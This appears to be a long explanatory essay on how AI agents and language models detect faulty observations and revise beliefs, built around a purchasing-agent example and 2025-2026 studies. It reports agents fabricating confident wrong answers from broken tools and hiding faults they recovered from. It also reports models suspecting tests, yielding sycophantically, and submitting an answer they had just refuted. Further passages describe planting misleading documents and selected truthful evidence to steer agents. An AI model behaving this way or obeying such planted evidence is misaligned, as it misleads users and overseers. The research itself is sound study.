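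A detector that compared the spacecraft's movements with predicted ones had the highest average AUROC, 0.874. It was also the slowest to raise an alarm, taking an average of 272 of the 334 steps that remained after a fault began. Mittag and colleagues set its alarm threshold at the highest score it gave to held-out normal data, so many faults scored above normal without passing the threshold.

Even perfect detection of prediction failures would not reveal their causes. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), a review of large forecasting models, describes the main challenge as distinguishing true anomalies from changed conditions, a misspecified model and harmless variation.

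### Finding the cause

Engineers can narrow down the cause by monitoring several residuals. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) describes a system with a separate residual for each possible fault, each designed to be unaffected by the other faults. In a simulated chemical reactor, the system distinguishes a failing cooling system from a failing sensor.

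The purchasing agent could do something similar by checking the storeroom against both the tracking page and the promised delivery date. If the tracking page doesn't match what is in the storeroom, the tracker is wrong. A parcel that isn't in the storeroom by the promised date is late.

The easiest test is to repeat the observation. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), which studies how agents recover from stale or missing information, distinguishes a refresh, in which the agent queries its environment again, from replanning, in which it reconsiders the information it already has. Replanning won't update the tracking page if it is an hour out of date.

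Repeating the observation exposes only temporary errors. To find a lasting fault in the tracker, the agent needs an independent source, such as a colleague who can look in the storeroom. The carrier's chatbot would not be independent if it read the same database as the tracking page.

The agent can also run a test whose result depends on which explanation is right. For example, it can place a small trial order and have someone check the storeroom on day five. If several later parcels are also missing, a slower service becomes more likely than bad luck.

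### Choosing a test

Suppose that after seeing the blank page, the agent considers four explanations. The table shows each explanation's probability and what it predicts for three quick tests.

| Explanation | Probability | Reload the page | Look up a parcel known to have arrived | Look in the storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off display error | 0.2 | Delivery shown | Delivery shown | Parcel there |
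| Lasting tracker fault | 0.3 | Blank | Blank | Parcel there |
| Usual service, one late parcel | 0.1 | Blank | Delivery shown | No parcel |
| Slower service | 0.4 | Blank | Delivery shown | No parcel |

The agent can measure its uncertainty by entropy, the average surprisal of learning which explanation is true:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here H is 1.85 bits. The expected information from a test is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result:

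expected information = H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)

The storeroom check has an even chance of finding the parcel. If the parcel is there, the two tracker explanations have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. If it isn't, the late parcel and the slower service have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. The agent therefore expects the check to reduce entropy by 1 bit, to an average of 0.85 bits.

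The agent may care less about the exact cause than about whether to keep its supplier. Applying the same formula only to whether the service is slower gives different values. The trial order in the table uses the earlier figures, which give a parcel a 0.5 probability of still being missing on day five under the slower service and 0.02 under the usual one.

| Test | Information about the cause | Information about whether the service is slower |
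|---|---|---|
| Reload the page | 0.72 bits | 0.17 bits |
| Look up a parcel known to have arrived | 0.88 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Look in the storeroom | 1.00 bits | 0.61 bits |
| Place a trial order | 0.26 bits | 0.26 bits |

Looking up an old parcel is nearly as good as the storeroom check for finding the cause, but less than half as good for deciding about the supplier. The agent should also consider how long each check takes. Reloading the page takes a second, so the agent may as well do that first. A trial order takes five days, so it makes more sense once the storeroom check has ruled out a tracker fault.

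The calculation covers only the explanations on the list. If the storeroom contains an empty box with the right label, the agent needs a new explanation.

### Do AI agents check their observations?

Agents are much better at noticing error messages than wrong data. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) put faults into the tools that six language models used for tasks such as booking travel. The models treated the result as a problem in 91 per cent of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 59 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 27 per cent of trials in which the tool had worked.

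Models with extra reasoning noticed faults 9 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action more often but completed the task no more reliably. Kraishan also told two Claude models to check every result, which made no clear difference. In an earlier study, *Tools Fail* (2024), prompts did help models doubt a broken calculator. Kraishan suggests that judging a single output on request is easier than noticing an error in the middle of a task.

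Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found a similar pattern in 2,100 runs with four models, none of them among today's strongest. When a tool was set to return incomplete data, the models gave a confident wrong answer in 38 per cent of runs, compared with 15 per cent when it was set to deny access. One agent reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half the rows. In 91 per cent of runs with incomplete or garbled data, agents repeated the faulty call no more than once.

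Monitoring the agents with a second, stronger model and code that checked their answers against the tool outputs reduced confident wrong answers from 17 to 11 per cent of all runs. But recalculating the revenue from the same incomplete rows would give $32,000 again, so the check needs another source, such as a separate count of how many rows there should be.

Agents can also reach the right answer without saying that anything went wrong. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, started with successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The researchers altered one essential tool output in one of six ways to make it faulty, then let the agent continue with tools that worked correctly. They did this 3,175 times with three models.

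The agents still gave the correct answer in 87.5 per cent of the runs the researchers judged. In 54.8 per cent they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71 to 78 per cent. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice wrong evidence that was fluently written.

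Recovering without reporting the fault may be good enough for a single question. It does not show that the agent detected the fault, because the answer could have come from later searches or from the model's training. It also leaves no warning for the next task. A purchasing agent that found its parcel without recording the tracker fault would rely on the same blank page next week.

### When a reliable tool stops working

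*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Agents used three groups of interchangeable tools to schedule meetings, and only one group worked at a time. At set points in a 90-turn session, the working group could change without notice. A call to the wrong group returned only a failure message. In comparison runs, the working group stayed the same.

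The table shows how often each model completed its task, with and without a change to a group that had never worked before. It also shows an accuracy score, the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group in each period after a possible change.

| Model | Turns completed, no change | Turns completed, new group | Accuracy, normal prompt | Accuracy, adaptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
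| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 completed most tasks despite its low accuracy because it kept calling several groups at once, which is a sensible precaution if calls use few resources. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often settled on one group early and stayed with it, whether or not that group still worked.

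The adaptive prompt told agents to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch tool groups after a failure. It greatly helped the two more capable models but made little difference to the others. This rule suits Ye's test, in which a group that fails once keeps failing until the next change. If tools also failed at random, the rule would make an agent abandon good ones, so the agent should retry the call before switching. Ye leaves tools that fail at random to future work.

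### Steering an agent through its observations

A serious objection to making agents revise their beliefs readily is that anyone who controls what an agent sees can then control what it believes. A dishonest competitor could send the purchasing agent false reports of late deliveries until it changed suppliers.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* with agents that search for information and write long reports. They planted documents supporting a false conclusion among the search results. Without the planted documents, no report adopted the false conclusion. With one, an average of 54.7 per cent did, and five raised this only to 58.3 per cent. The rate was 85.5 per cent when the documents arrived just before the agent wrote its report, leaving no time for further research.

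Five language models with search tools had classified every planted document as misleading when asked to check it. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested ran on three of these models, so an inability to recognise false evidence does not fully explain the agents' failure. Combining instructions to verify evidence with a check of the finished report helped two of three models considerably, but 62 per cent of the third model's reports still adopted the false conclusion.

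Distrust may not prevent a harmful action either. *Beyond Belief* (2026) had models rate the credibility of false notices and then gave them related requests. In one comparison, four open-weight models carried out 93 to 99 per cent of the requests, and their compliance was not significantly linked to their credibility ratings. Four of the five models tested carried out harmful requests more often when they were not asked for a rating.

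### Can an agent learn whom to trust?

The usual reply is that an agent should treat its trust in a source as a belief it can revise. An agent with fixed trust is easy to mislead. Suppose it assumes that each message is right with probability 0.66, an illustrative figure from *Knowledge through social networks*. If it treats messages as independent, ten messages supporting a claim will raise its belief in that claim from 5 per cent to 98 per cent, even if one person wrote all ten.

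*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes Bayesian models that revise belief in a claim and trust in its source together. Suppose the agent receives an email saying that its supplier has a new bank account. It gives the claim a prior probability of 0.05 and the sender a 0.8 chance of being reliable. A reliable sender would report a change only if it were true, while an unreliable one would report it half the time regardless. The probability of receiving the email is

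0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14

After the email, the agent's probability for the claim has risen to 0.32, and its estimate of the sender's reliability has fallen sharply to 0.29.

The method works badly when the agent's beliefs are wrong. Suppose the account really has changed, and the sender then truthfully reports another event that the agent considers equally unlikely. Trust in the sender falls to 4 per cent, and the agent gives each true claim a probability of only 9 per cent. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn report "disastrous" results for one influential model that judges sources by the agent's existing beliefs.

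An agent is safer judging sources by outcomes it can check, such as whether a parcel was in the storeroom when the tracker recorded its delivery. *Bench2Robust* (2026) keeps a related record for tools. For each tool and type of error, it estimates how often a task still succeeds after the error, and puts the estimates in the agent's prompt. But a source with a good record could still deceive the agent later. A dishonest supplier could deliver a hundred small orders on time, then take the money for a large one and deliver nothing.

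Trusting reliable sources also does little to protect an agent from true facts selected to mislead it. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged true statements about news events to suggest 1,090 rumours that the statements did not establish. For example, posts about a siege mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and an agent concluded that there were 13 hostages. Twelve of 14 models accepted more than 65 per cent of the rumours. Acceptance stayed above 50 per cent when five agents voted, because they had all read the same posts.

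The agent can defend itself by considering how someone chose the evidence. Suppose a competitor forwards ten genuine complaints about late parcels. If these were a random sample of the supplier's deliveries, they would favour a slower service over the usual one by 25^10, or about 95 trillion to 1. But even the usual service would produce about 200 late parcels in 10,000 deliveries. The competitor could find ten complaints whether or not the service had slowed, so the Bayes factor is close to 1.

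Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports a claim. The monitor improved the accuracy of agents' decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points.

An attacker who controls enough sources can defeat most of these defences. The method in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) searches for a reliable subset of sensors, but its guarantees require a limit on how many the attacker controls. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents methods that can work even when more than half the sensors are compromised, but only under certain conditions. If an attacker controls everything the agent sees, including its checks, the agent cannot find the truth by changing how much it trusts each source.

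The purchasing agent can require stronger evidence for costly actions than for changes of belief. If an email raises the probability that the supplier has a new account to 32 per cent, the agent has good reason to phone the supplier on a number it already had, but not to send money to the new account. Refusing to revise its beliefs would not make the agent safe, because it would keep paying into the old account after a genuine change.

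## Do language models accept evidence that contradicts them?

On 17 November 2025, a day before Google released its language model Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model the date. Its training data ended in 2024. BusinessGhana reports that Gemini 3 accused Karpathy of trying to trick it. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results from 2025, it dismissed them as AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. With the tool on, Gemini 3 checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

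Even with search, models sometimes treated recent information as fake. In February 2026, a user published extracts from the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro writes before it answers. When asked which language models were the most advanced, it found search results about models newer than its training data, such as GPT-5.2, and its reasoning described them as fictional. When it found recent political news while answering another question, it called the results "almost certainly simulated" and suspected it was being tested. Its final answers were still nearly always reasonable.

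Users have reported the same problem on Google's developer forum. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user complained that Gemini 2 models treated anything newer than their training data as a mistake. Around January 2026, the user raoul described in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)* how a Google model, shown a picture of a log with a 2026 date, assumed that the log had a bug. These anecdotes do not show how common the problem is, or whether Gemini 4 models still have it.

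### Was the suspicion reasonable?

Gemini 3 had some reason to be suspicious, because people can paste fake articles into a chatbot and developers test models with invented scenarios. Its training data was also misleading, because a model trained on text collected in 2024 has only seen 2026 described in forecasts, fiction and mistakes.

The more basic error was Gemini 3's prior belief that the year was 2024. Google released the model in November 2025, so the public could not have used it in 2024. Even without news articles, a model should expect the current date to be well past the end of its training data, because companies take months to train and release a model and people keep using it long afterwards.

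Suppose a model nevertheless starts with odds of only 1:9 that the year is 2025. If it estimates that a trickster could produce articles as convincing as real ones, each pasted article has a Bayes factor of about 1, and the odds stay at 1:9 however many it reads. A working search tool is much harder to fake. If the model puts a trickster's chance of faking one at 1 in 1,000, search results that confirm the date raise the odds to 1,000:9, a probability of about 99 per cent. By this reasoning, Gemini 3 was right to give more weight to the search tool than to Karpathy's screenshots.

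The "dead giveaways" are harder to defend. The news was real, so what Gemini 3 pointed to in the images to support its belief was not evidence that the news was false.

In the February extracts, the model extended the excuse to the search tool. If everything the model sees may be part of a simulation, no search result can count against the idea. A perfect simulation of 2026 would also look exactly like 2026, so the idea makes no predictions that would distinguish it from the real date. The model should therefore answer most questions the same way whether or not it is in a simulation, and it usually did. The suspicion could still do harm if it led a model to take less care because it thought the consequences weren't real.

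### Rules for changing one's mind

These conversations are examples of in-context belief revision, in which text in the prompt changes what a language model states or acts on, but not its weights. To study this under controlled conditions, researchers need a standard for rational belief change.

One standard for revising beliefs comes from logic. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of belief revision, now called AGM after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the AGM model and its descendants still form the core of the field. The theory treats an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences together with everything that follows from them. As *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains, the agent revises this set by removing whatever conflicts with the new belief, then adding the new belief.

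A list of postulates limits the result of belief revision. Camargo (2026) stresses in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that these postulates describe rational revision, so people who break them are being irrational and do not refute the theory.

| Postulate | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Accept the new information | Told that a parcel is late, the agent believes that it is late |
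| Consistency | Do not hold contradictory beliefs, unless the new information contradicts itself | It stops believing that the parcel came on time |
| Inclusion | Add only the new information and what follows from it and the old beliefs | Told that the delivery van is green, it does not also conclude that the driver is new |
| Vacuity | If the new information conflicts with nothing, add it and keep everything else | Told that the van is green, it gives up no other belief |
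| Extensionality | React in the same way to the same information in different words | "The parcel is late" and "the parcel is not on time" have the same effect |
| Preservation | Keep beliefs that the new information does not affect | It still believes that Monday is a holiday |

*AGM-Bench* tested seven language models against these postulates in 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. It also used the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, which cover several revisions in a row. For example, an agent told that a parcel will come on Tuesday, and then that it will come on Wednesday instead, should end up with the same beliefs as if it had been told only about Wednesday.

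All seven models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they often changed more than necessary and dropped unrelated beliefs. Over several revisions, they also kept retracted information. Models trained to reason at length, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. Both are early 2025 models, well behind the current ones.

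A high score on Success can be a bad sign, because the postulate requires an agent to accept whatever it hears. Gemini 3 could have satisfied it by believing any forged article. The AGM postulates also treat belief as all or nothing, and they do not determine whether the purchasing agent should stop trusting the supplier or the tracker. They are more useful for judging how the agent's other beliefs change after it accepts the new information.

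### When someone withdraws a reason

An agent can lose a reason for a belief without getting evidence against the belief. Suppose the purchasing agent chose a supplier because a colleague recommended it, and the colleague then withdraws the recommendation. If the supplier is also the cheapest, the agent may still have good reason to choose it.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested how ten open-weight language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters respond when a statement in a problem is withdrawn. In the simplest task, SimplePriority, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one problem, A scored 7, B scored 9 and C scored 5, and B had priority. After the model chose B, the researchers withdrew the statement that B had priority and asked again. B was still correct because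 it had the highest score. In other problems, another candidate had a higher score, so the correct answer changed.

The models chose correctly every time before the withdrawal. Afterwards they were right in 93.1 per cent of cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7 per cent of those where it should stay the same. Park and colleagues also adapted three established reasoning tests. One, bAbI, asks where people and objects are as a story develops, and the other two test logical inference.

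| Task | Correct before withdrawal | Correct after, answer should stay | Correct after, answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

A shortcut could produce the 93.1 per cent on SimplePriority without good revision. A model that always rejected the candidate who had lost priority, then picked the best of the others, would get every changing case right and every other case wrong. Some models reasoned this way when Park and colleagues asked them to explain their answers.

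Asking for a brief explanation raised accuracy on SimplePriority from 46.7 to 74.5 per cent in cases where the answer should stay the same. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence produced a much smaller gain, averaging 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks in the five models given such instructions. Larger models did not always do better. Qwen3-14B kept the correct answer in 17 per cent of cases, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B kept it in 91 per cent.

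Training worked better, but mainly on the task the models were trained on. Training five models on a task raised their accuracy on it, in cases where the answer should stay the same, by an average of 32 to 53 percentage points, depending on the task. Training on SimplePriority alone raised this accuracy by only 2 to 6 points on the other three tasks. The models may therefore have learned the pattern of a particular test more than a general habit of checking what evidence remains.

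The models may also have learned from human conversation that someone who withdraws a reason and then repeats the question is often hinting that the first answer was wrong. A person might also change a correct answer in response to that hint.

### Giving way to pressure

Researchers call it sycophancy when a language model tells users what they want to hear. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models put pleasing the user, or agreeing with a group, ahead of the truth. Gemini 3 did the opposite with Karpathy, who was right but could not get it to agree.

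A user's disagreement is some evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose users object to 30 per cent of a model's wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. An objection then has a Bayes factor of 3 against the answer. It should lower the model's confidence from 95 per cent to 86 per cent, which is still high enough to keep the answer. If the same user repeats the objection more firmly but gives no reason, the repetition adds almost no evidence.

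Simply talking to someone can also bias a model in that person's favour. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models judge who was in the wrong in personal conflicts described on Reddit. The models received each story in parts, either by reading it or in conversation with a simulated version of the poster. They took the poster's side more often after a conversation, although the evidence was the same. In a similar test with simulated patients, conversation made the models worse at judging how urgent the symptoms were.

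A model can also agree with a claim that it would reject if asked directly. In *When models know better*, a user gave Gemini three false premises written in an authoritative academic style, including a circle with four corners. Gemini invented terms and equations to support all three. Later in the same session, it answered direct questions on the three subjects correctly. It had the correct information throughout, so its agreement was not evidence that it had revised its view. This was one person's test with three prompts, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs.

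Making models more willing to revise their conclusions does not solve the problem. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya et al., 2024) tested about 30 language models on reasoning problems in which a new premise sometimes undermined an earlier conclusion. The models that were good at revising often did worse when no revision was needed. A test that includes only one kind of case would therefore favor either models that always revise or models that never do.

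### Can the model predict its own change of mind?

Bayes' rule provides another standard. A Bayesian agent expects new evidence to change its beliefs, but cannot expect them to move in a particular direction on average:

E(future belief | present belief) = present belief

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The purchasing agent's belief in its supplier was one when the agent checked the tracking page, because its two possible updated beliefs averaged out to the 0.9 it started with. If an agent knows it will become more confident whatever happens, it should already be more confident.

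Researchers can test a language model by showing it a series of outcomes, drawing the next outcome at random from the model's prediction, adding it to the series and repeating. Outcomes drawn this way contain no new information about the world, so the model's average prediction should not drift. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) ran tests of this kind on artificial problems such as coin flips and found that language models failed them. *Position* (2026), which argues that systems for coordinating AI agents should follow Bayes' rule, cautions that the results can depend on the wording of the prompt.

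In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt started with five answers the model had given separately, or when the model received extra training.

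Stable beliefs can still be wrong. An agent that ignored all evidence would pass the martingale test perfectly, because its future belief would always equal its present one. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78 per cent of the time when it answered once. Accuracy fell to 50 per cent when Kim and colleagues used its long series of answers instead, and returned to 78 per cent when they added the five separate answers.

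He and colleagues used the same principle to measure whether models talk themselves further into their first opinion. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned about forecasts, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate language model rated the belief expressed at each step. The researchers then fitted a line,

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

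where M is the Martingale Score. A Bayesian would have an M of zero. With an M of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80 per cent moves 6 percentage points further upwards in a step than one that starts at 20 per cent.

M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt in which a single model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for contested opinions. Asking the models to think critically made little difference. Across all the experiments, M averaged 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it. In forecasting, higher values of M were associated with less accurate predictions. Random errors in the first rating would lower M, so they would not explain the positive values.

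These models became more committed as they reasoned, but He and colleagues tested how the models handled their own arguments and left the models' response to new outside evidence for later work. A model that strengthens its opinion this way could still give it up as soon as a user objects.

### From observations to actions

Games with hidden information allow a closer comparison, because researchers can calculate what a player should believe after each move. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain had Llama 3.1 70B play two-player poker and collected 1,084 of its stated beliefs about its opponent's hand. They compared these with two Bayesian references, one based only on the visible cards and one that also used the opponent's bets.

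The model gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17 per cent, when the reference figure was 66 per cent. Its belief changes were three to six times too large and had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the changes the evidence justified. Ilanyan and Jain call this belief inertia. The term is a little misleading, because the model changed its stated beliefs a great deal. But it changed them by about the same amount whether a bet revealed a lot or almost nothing.

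A model's statements may also differ from what its network represents. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 70B, in a simple repeated game, a form of poker and a game in which one player has a secret identity. They fitted linear probes, simple formulas that predicted hidden facts about the game from the network's internal activity. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the models' statements.

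The internal estimates also followed Bayes' rule less closely as a game went on. Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between the changes in these estimates and the changes that Bayes' rule required. It fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the simple repeated game, and by the third turn of the other two. In the repeated game, Llama 3.1 70B's estimates changed by about the right amount at first and by too little later. In Ilanyan and Jain's poker games, the same model's stated beliefs changed too much.

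Even good estimates of the opponent's strategy did not lead the models to choose good moves. In the repeated game, the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34 per cent of the possible improvement over random moves. When the researchers added the probe's estimates to the prompt, the models changed their moves considerably but did not consistently earn more.

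The 95 per cent figure may reflect the information available to the model rather than what the model believed. The opponent's strategy was close to a simple count of its past moves, and Sobotka and colleagues found that a formula fitted directly to those moves predicted the strategy about as well as the probe did. But the models also played worse than they would have by acting on their stated beliefs, a result that does not depend on the probe. A purchasing agent with the same fault could write that its supplier had become slow and still order as if nothing had changed.

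### Stubborn, compliant or bad at weighing evidence?

Results on how language models respond to new evidence are mixed. The models don't consistently update too little, as they would if they were simply stubborn, or too much, as they would if they were simply compliant. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) even describes forecasts that moved in the opposite direction from the one the news supported.

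Coin flips make it possible to measure the size of the error. If a coin could have any bias, with all biases equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian probability of heads after h heads in n flips is

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

After 75 heads in 100 flips, the estimated chance of heads should be about 75 per cent. Samanta and colleagues showed seven models 100 flips, one at a time, and asked for a prediction after each. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50 per cent. Larger models distinguished the coins better but often went too far towards 0 or 100 per cent.

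A single prediction cannot show how firmly a model holds a belief. One head in two flips and 20 heads in 40 both lead to an estimate of 50 per cent for the chance of heads. After ten more heads, the first estimate should rise to 86 per cent and the second to only 60. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this difference to measure how firmly models held a belief, expressed as an equivalent number of flips. They gave nine open-weight models the results of 64 flips, either as a full list or as counts of heads and tails, then added 16 new flips and observed how far the estimate moved.

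A Bayesian would count both the full record and the summary as 64 flips. The models weighted the full record as if it contained between 20 and 53 flips, and the summary as if it described between 9 and 151. The table shows four of the models. Li and colleagues asked either how many heads to expect in the next 100 flips or how probable heads was on the next flip, two questions that should reveal the same belief.

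| Model | Full record, next 100 flips | Summary, next 100 flips | Full record, next flip | Summary, next flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

These differences affect how far new evidence moves a model's estimate. Suppose the estimate is 50 per cent and 12 of 16 new flips are heads. If the old evidence is worth 64 flips, the estimate should rise to 55 per cent. A model that treated the old evidence as worth 9 flips would rise to 66 per cent, and one that treated it as worth 151 would rise to only 52. An observer would call the first model too easily swayed and the second too stubborn, although both had seen the same evidence.

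The same model can seem to ignore new evidence or accept it, depending on the question. When a source told Llama 3.1 8B how likely heads was, new flips did not change its estimate for the next 100 flips. Asked about only the next flip, it gave the same report as much weight as 54 flips. Layout also mattered. In three models, 16 new flips hardly changed the prediction of the next outcome when Li and colleagues added them to the end of the existing line instead of putting them on a new one.

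Poor weighting of evidence therefore explains these results better than a general tendency to resist or yield. Li and colleagues propose that the models re-estimate the weight of their evidence each time from the text in their context, rather than keeping a running count. Pressure from users may still be a separate problem, because a model that does the arithmetic perfectly could still be sycophantic.

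Reasoning in writing before answering largely corrected the error in three of the open-weight models. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated from the total. They gave the 64 flips the weight of 58 to 67 flips, whether they saw a summary or the full record. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the flips a weight close to 64 in both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55 to 73 per cent of the weight it gave the full record.

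The coin-flip results have a practical use for any agent that keeps notes, although most real evidence is not a list of coin flips. If the purchasing agent writes only that a supplier is "usually on time", it can no longer tell whether that was based on 5 parcels or 500. It should record how many parcels were on time and how many were late, and recalculate from those counts when the next parcel fails to arrive.

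## Do agents revise their models while they act?

A chatbot gets most of its evidence from the user, but an agent has to collect much of its own. It can press a button to see what happens, repeat a measurement, or look for the observation most likely to prove it wrong. If it does none of these things, it may never see the evidence against its world model. In unfamiliar games and laboratory tasks, the models tested in 2025 and early 2026 often kept theories that their own observations contradicted. Newer models have reached near-perfect scores on one set of games that the earlier ones failed, so some of those conclusions are out of date.

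### Learning the rules of a new world

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutumnBench, a set of 43 small worlds on coloured grids. Some resemble Atari games, and others simulate things like growing plants or building sandcastles. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results by chance. An agent first explores a world without any goal or score. It can move, click on a square, wait, or reset the world to its starting state, and it decides when it is ready for a test.

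Each world has three tests, for 129 in all. In one, the agent watches a partly hidden sequence and picks the missing part of the last picture from six options. In another, a rule of the world changes partway through, and the agent has to report when. In the third, a planning test, the agent must arrange part of the grid in a given way without resetting.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models: Claude 4 Sonnet, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. People did better than the models in every world and on all three kinds of test. Using a more expensive model improved scores in 25 of the worlds but not in the other 18.

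AutumnBench compares the models with fairly successful people rather than typical ones, which makes the gap look larger. About 20 people attempted each problem, and some made little effort, so the researchers used the 80th-percentile score to represent an engaged person. If 5 of the 20 solved a planning problem, the human score for it was 1, the maximum. Each model had only one attempt per problem, so a model with the same one-in-four chance of success would average 0.25.

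People also reset more often than the models' average in 33 of the 43 worlds. A reset lets an agent repeat an experiment from the same starting point and change one thing. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 worlds, but o3 reset at least once in all but three. After a reset, people repeated more of their earlier actions than the models did. On a scale where 1 means that the actions before and after a reset followed the same sequence, people averaged 0.64 and the models between 0.19 and 0.36.

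Repeating a sequence with one step changed is a good way to test a hypothesis. The models' written reasoning mostly treated clicks and key presses as the only informative actions. But people who were just practising would also repeat sequences. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that they found only an association, and that showing that resets improve learning would require an experiment that controls their use.

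The most relevant finding is that, in the hidden-picture test, models sometimes recognised that new observations contradicted a rule they had learned, but still used that rule to choose their answer. This finding comes from reading the models' reasoning traces, the text they write before acting, and not from the test scores. It is good evidence that models make this mistake, but weaker evidence of how often they make it.

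### Experiments whose results go unused

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tried to count such mistakes by running agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific fields. Some tasks had a fairly standard procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metals dissolved in a solution or work out the layout of a hidden electrical circuit. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind current models.

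The researchers analysed about 620 of the runs in detail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each run as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments to an answer, and marked the links between them, such as evidence that contradicted a hypothesis. The researchers then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. In 68 per cent of the runs, the agent ignored evidence it had collected. In 71 per cent it never updated a belief, and in 26 per cent it revised a belief because of contrary evidence. These rates differed considerably between models.

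| Pattern found in the run | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 77% | 81% | 35% |
| A hypothesis never tested | 44% | 48% | 72% |
| No belief updated | 78% | 57% | 82% |
| A belief revised after contrary evidence | 21% | 41% | 13% |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 24% | 23% | 8% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to identify a compound from its spectrum, which shows how many hydrogen atoms produce each signal. It simulated the spectrum of its best candidate, an isopropyl ester. One signal came from six hydrogen atoms in the simulation but only three in the real data. The agent concluded, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." But it then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations "can have errors".

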